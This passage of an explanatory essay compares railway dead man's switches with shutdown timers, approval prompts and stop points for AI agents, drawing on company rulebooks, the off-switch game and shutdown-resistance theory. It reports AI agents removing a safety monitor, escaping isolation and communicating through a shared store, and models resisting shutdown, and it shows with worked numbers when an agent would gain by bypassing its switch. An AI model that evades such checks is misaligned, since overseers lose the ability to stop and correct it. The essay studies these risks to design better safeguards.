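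What a car does when its driver fails the test matters as much as the test itself. If the car only switched off its assistance, it would return control to someone who had just failed to respond. Htin describes a similar handover in the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they were too detached from the flight to recover. Slowing a car to a stop is closer to a fail-safe default, although a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

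### Written rules for models

A developer can also put the default in the rules that it trains a model to follow. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rulebook for its models, required a "shutdown timer" whenever a model worked autonomously. Before the work began, the user and the model had to share an understanding of the scope of autonomy, which covered what the model could do, what it could spend and when it had to ask for approval. When the timer ran out, the model had to stop acting until the user checked in by confirming a new scope.

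The rulebook set no standard length for the timer. In one example, a model planning a business trip to London proposed a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for the bookings. If the model delegated work to other agents, they had to stay within the same scope and obey any order to stop. Otherwise, a timer could stop the original agent while the others kept working.

OpenAI also tried to make stopping less harmful. The model was supposed to plan for an abrupt shutdown before taking a step it could not reverse, for example by making a backup or recording what it had done. Otherwise, an agent that stops halfway through moving files could leave its user worse off than if it had finished.

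This timer was an instruction to the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the rulebook. Software outside the model could enforce the same limit, because a language model can only request the use of a tool, and the surrounding application carries out the request. OpenAI recommended recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform could check and enforce it. An application that rejected every request after the latest time would stop the agent's actions even if the model ignored its instructions.

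OpenAI has revised the rulebook since then, including on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement of that update, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new edition tells the model to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to report evidence that somebody has compromised that oversight. It also now lets users override the rule on limiting side effects.

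A model that accepts every attempt to shut it down still depends on somebody making the attempt. A working kill switch is valuable, but only a time limit or a similar default covers the case where nobody tries. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models did not yet fully follow its new rules. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor.

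Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Claude keeps working until it finds such evidence, with no regular check-in or timer, so a thief who hides the theft well would not trigger the rule.

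Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Like the other two companies' documents, it describes how a model should behave, but a model can still violate it.

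### Approval prompts and approval by habit

An AI agent that asks permission before each action has the strictest default. The user's approval is the check-in, and the agent does nothing until it receives it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule to actions, since the system denies whatever nobody has explicitly permitted. When the application holds back each request until the user responds, the default does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

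Requiring approval for every action takes up the user's time. If an agent needs 300 actions to finish a task and the user takes 20 seconds to consider each one, the user will spend 100 minutes approving work they delegated to save time. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rulebook that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person whose job is simply to approve a computer's decisions adds only a "veneer of human oversight". People also tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Htin cites a 2016 study in which a robot guided participants through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one.

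Approving prompts by habit resembles the reflex responses of drowsy train drivers, while turning the prompts off is closer to weighting the pedal. Train crews hid this from supervisors, but AI users can often turn prompts off openly because the developer provides a setting for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user has chosen to have code changes applied automatically, and the model correctly edits the code without asking. People turn prompts off for much the same reason crews weighted the pedal, because the check-ins interrupt their work or make it less comfortable.

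A train pedal was meant only to show that the driver was there, while an approval is also meant to show that the user has considered a particular action and agreed to it. A user who clicks "yes" without reading gives up that review, but the agent will still stop when they leave the desk. A user who turns the prompts off loses both the review and this stop, and the agent can carry on alone until it finishes or reaches some other limit.

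An agent can prompt users less often by asking them to approve more at once. Under OpenAI's 2025 approach, a user approves a whole task in advance, with limits on tools, cost and time, and the agent must ask again only to exceed those limits. This default is weaker than requiring approval for every action, because the agent can run unattended until the time limit expires. But the user has fewer requests to review and more reason to read each one. For systems that act too quickly for anybody to review, Manheim and Homewood note that engineers have to set the limits beforehand and enforce them in software. They caution that this works only where engineers can define the possible situations well enough, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent.

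Designers can also make each approval harder to give by reflex. Htin recommends deliberate friction, such as a sentencing system that makes judges enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score. If the two conflict, the judge has to reconcile them. An AI agent could similarly ask its user to choose between two plans, or to type the name of the folder it is about to delete. Such checks resemble the "cognitive" alerter that the NTSB wanted for trains and, like it, give people more reason to turn them off.

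## Where the comparison between trains and AI breaks down

AI designs that stop when check-ins cease borrow the railway rule that a missing signal should trigger a stop. The rule works well on trains because the device tests the person driving, a stopped train is usually safer than a moving one, and a train does nothing to keep its switch from working. One brake system also reaches every car, and the brakes usually act before the train has gone far. All these conditions are weaker for AI, though each objection to the comparison has a reply.

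### Presence without control

When a train driver collapses, nobody is driving, but an AI agent whose overseer collapses carries on as before, whether it was behaving well or badly. The overseer's presence is also weak evidence that the agent is behaving well, because someone can check in on time while the agent does something they have not noticed or do not understand.

Perez cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people cannot provide this oversight and that requiring it lends the algorithms legitimacy. Even people with direct control often fail to intervene. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, but pilots do so in only about 3 percent of such cases.

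It may also be unclear whose presence to test. A train has one driver at a time, while the model's developer, the company using the agent and the server operator each control part of an AI agent. An employee of the company using the agent could check in regularly even if nobody at the developer was watching for faults in the model.

A check-in for an AI system also usually arrives as a message, which an outsider can fake more easily than a foot on a pedal. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. Someone who can fake a stop command that way could probably fake a check-in too, so software outside the agent needs to verify who sent each check-in.

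Trains and AI differ here partly in degree. At Hinton, a pressed pedal would have been weak evidence that the freight crew were alert. Railways added automatic train control, which checks the train itself, to deal with drivers who were present but mistaken. Software that monitors an agent's actions could do a similar job. The check-in would then only need to guard against nobody being available to respond to the monitor's warnings.

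### When stopping is dangerous

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab.

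No locomotive was now replacing the air that leaked from the brakes. Just before 1 a.m., the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic about fifteen minutes later, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

A dead man's switch could not have helped, because the train was already stopped with its engine off. It was safe only while something maintained the air pressure or enough hand brakes held it. Canada's transport ministry responded with orders on how to secure trains after they stop. The orders included a ban on leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

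Stopping a chemical plant can cause an accident. The plant may hold material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and a sudden loss of power can let the reaction run out of control or release toxic gas. Operators and automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a set order. An international standard for machinery likewise distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

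Stopping an AI agent can leave scheduled tasks waiting and instructions half carried out, and it can cut off a service that people need. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a review of research priorities in AI safety, notes that critical tasks such as driving have to pass to another system after a shutdown. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, which could take days to recover.

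If nobody checked in on the newest model, the provider could switch to an older, weaker one with a better-known record instead of stopping the service, much as a hospital switches to a generator in a power cut. The provider would need to test the changeover in advance and keep enough computers free to run the older model. But both models might share the same flaw, and after several generations the older one might be too weak to do the work. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

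Many spacecraft have a safe mode as well as a command-loss timer, which makes them try to restore contact when commands from Earth stop. In safe mode, they turn off non-essential equipment, keep their solar panels facing the Sun and wait for instructions. An AI agent could likewise lose its permission to make changes, except to finish or undo its current step and save its records, and then wait. A safe mode would be harder to design for a general-purpose agent, because engineers know what a spacecraft needs to survive, but the agent could be in the middle of almost any task when its timer expires.

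The same difficulty affects the stop procedure in Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. It must leave the system in a "safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define this state or explain how to reach it. A sensible reading is that people can then leave the system alone without serious harm. For a program that ranks job applications, that may mean switching it off. An agent moving a hospital's records may need to complete or reverse the transfer before stopping, and one that controls a water pump may need to hand control to a simpler controller. The provider would have to work out the safe state for each use.

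Many agents may fall outside the requirement. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also postponed the requirement, along with the other duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### A machine with a reason to avoid its switch

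A train resists stopping only through its momentum, but a capable AI agent could work out how its switch operates and try to defeat it. The agent could do this even without a survival instinct, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal. For example, an agent with the goal of fetching coffee cannot fetch it after someone switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

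- It can act immediately, which gives the human a value of *U*, positive or negative.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, because the human's decision reveals which it is.

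The following illustration, built on their model, adds a dead man's switch. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1:

Acting immediately = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7

Waiting for a reliable overseer = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

Waiting is better by 2 because the overseer blocks the harmful action. Now suppose the overseer is absent a fraction *q* of the time, and the robot must stop whenever nobody responds. Stopping is worth 0, so waiting is worth:

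9(1 − *q*)

This falls below 7 once *q* exceeds 2/9, or about 22 percent. If the overseer is away more often than that, even a robot trying to serve the human would expect to do better by bypassing the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human's decision to switch off a robot with a lightning strike that stops it. Only the human's decision gives the robot evidence that its action was bad. An overseer's absence is more like the lightning strike, because it has nothing to do with whether the action was good.

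A robot that was less sure of its judgement would have reason to wait even if the overseer was away more often. If the chance of harm in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.1, acting would be worth 1 and waiting for a reliable overseer would be worth 7, so waiting would be better as long as the overseer was away less than six-sevenths of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little confidence in its judgement will be ineffective.

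Designers could also make the switch pause the work instead of ending it. Suppose the overseer reviews the action on returning, and the action keeps a fraction *d* of its value after the delay. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *q*) + 9*dq*. If *d* is at least 7/9, or about 78 percent, this value never falls below 7, however often the overseer is away. A pause therefore gives the robot less reason to bypass the switch, provided the work can wait.

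The original off-switch game assumes that the human can judge the AI's action correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the AI to know things that the human does not. Even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human can then do best by avoiding shutdown. Surprisingly, allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer to the human less often.

An AI system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent interruptions if they reduce its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that some learning methods avoid this problem. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the value of the best available actions rather than the ones the system took, so interruptions need not distort what it learns. Another method, Sarsa, learns from the actions taken, but a simple change makes it safely interruptible. These results concern what a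 system learns from being interrupted, and do not rule out an agent that reasons its way to disabling the switch.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that can press their own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it or leave it alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his six assumptions. One is that the agent's preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

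Thornley's theorems show that agents meeting such conditions will often try to control the button, even when this means giving up something else they value. They usually try to prevent shutdown, but sometimes to cause it. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it can also strengthen the incentive to prevent shutdown, because a patient agent gives more weight to what it could achieve later.

The theorems apply only to agents that satisfy the assumptions, and a designer might try to build one with preferences about tampering. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot make disobeying a shutdown command completely unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They propose giving the command absolute priority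 over every other goal instead. Perez notes that this works only if the surrounding systems can handle the move to a safe state.

Experiments have produced shutdown resistance in several advanced models under artificial conditions, but do not show how common it is in ordinary use.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. Developers would put the AI inside a weak barrier, with an off switch just beyond it and a much stronger barrier around both. An AI too weak to reach the switch would pursue its secondary goal of doing useful work. An AI capable enough to worry its developers would break through the weak barrier and switch itself off. For example, developers could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it, so gaining unrestricted access to the web would trigger the shutdown.

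Conitzer acknowledges that this depends on strong assumptions. Developers would have to foresee every dangerous capability and give the AI an easy way to shut itself down before it acquired any of them. Capabilities would have to grow gradually enough for a model to trigger the switch before a dangerous capability appeared. The AI would have to press the switch immediately, and its developers would then have to stop building stronger models instead of strengthening the barrier. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that later found a way to shut itself down. The switch responds to the AI's capability, so it would not detect an absent overseer.

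A more direct protection is to put the dead man's switch where the agent cannot alter it, such as in software that controls its access to accounts. The agent's incentives then matter less, although it might still try to deceive the overseer into checking in.

### One brake for the whole machine

A train's brake pipe carries the stop signal to every car. Stopping safely on a busy railway also requires coordinating with nearby trains. Perez treats the railway as a halfway point between simple machines and AI agents. On current British trains, for instance, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. The driver can still stop the whole train with one control.

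An agent may have no such control. One company may run the model, while a program on another company's servers carries out the model's requests using tools that belong to others. Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene:

| Place | What stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | Use of a particular tool | The program, by another route | Company using the agent |
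| Program's server | That copy of the program | A copy restarted elsewhere | Company using the agent, or cloud operator |
| Model's servers | Replies from the model | The program and requests already under way | Model provider |
| Chips | Computing on those chips | Copies on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Equipment on that supply | Effects on other systems | Utility or data centre |

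None of these interventions can recall a message or payment that has already gone through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the wider process it belongs to, which other people and systems may already be continuing.

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the escaped agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software that they were meant only to read. That channel was another place to intervene, and someone trying to stop the agents as a group would have needed to know about it.

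Several companies may therefore have to act together, and Perez found no law requiring companies that share an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it. He compares this with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily, and one participant recalled that the group could not force members to do anything because they would quit.

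A dead man's switch has an advantage over a kill switch when an agent is scattered. With a kill switch, somebody has to find every part and send it a command. If every part instead needs a permission that expires after a few minutes, they all stop within minutes of the last renewal, even if nobody knows where they are. Letting these permissions expire is the closest equivalent to a loss of air in the brake pipe. Many online services already use access keys that expire, and the proposal to license AI chips applies the same idea to hardware.

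The companies involved would still have to agree on who issues the permissions, and a fault at the issuer could halt every agent that relied on it. Any part of the system that could run without permission would keep running if the permissions stopped, including a copy of a model whose weights are public.

### Stopping in time

A vigilance device lets a train travel a predictable distance before it brakes. For AI agents, the equivalent is the number of actions they can take before the timer expires:

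*N* = *n* × *r* × *T*

After their overseer's last check-in, agents could take *N* = *nrT* actions before the timer runs out, where *n* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of actions each takes per second and *T* is the length of the timer in seconds. With a 60-second timer, an agent that takes one action every two seconds could take 30 actions, and a thousand such agents could take 30,000. With the 24-hour limit in OpenAI's example of booking a trip, a single agent could take 43,200 actions. If one in a hundred were irreversible, that would be 432 irreversible actions.

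A shorter timer reduces the average number of irreversible actions per cycle but requires the overseer to check in more often. Keeping the average to one would require a 200-second timer, or 432 check-ins a day. An overseer who had to check in that often would probably start responding by habit. Even one irreversible action could cause serious harm. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and stopping the agent afterwards would not reverse the sales.

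Perez therefore proposes that some actions become final only after a delay. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable. If the delay is longer than the timer, people can still cancel everything the agent did after the last check-in. With a ten-minute timer and a fifteen-minute delay, they would have at least five minutes to do so. Perez would delay only actions that could do enough harm to justify it, and would make exceptions where waiting would itself be dangerous.

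A designer could also limit the number of irreversible actions between check-ins. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete only three files before asking again, however fast it worked.

Automatic monitoring could sometimes stop an agent before its timer expired. In one study that Perez cites, a monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes one step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, enough for software to suspend the agent but rarely enough for a person to read the alert and decide what to do. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them, in case it does harm before any stop takes effect.
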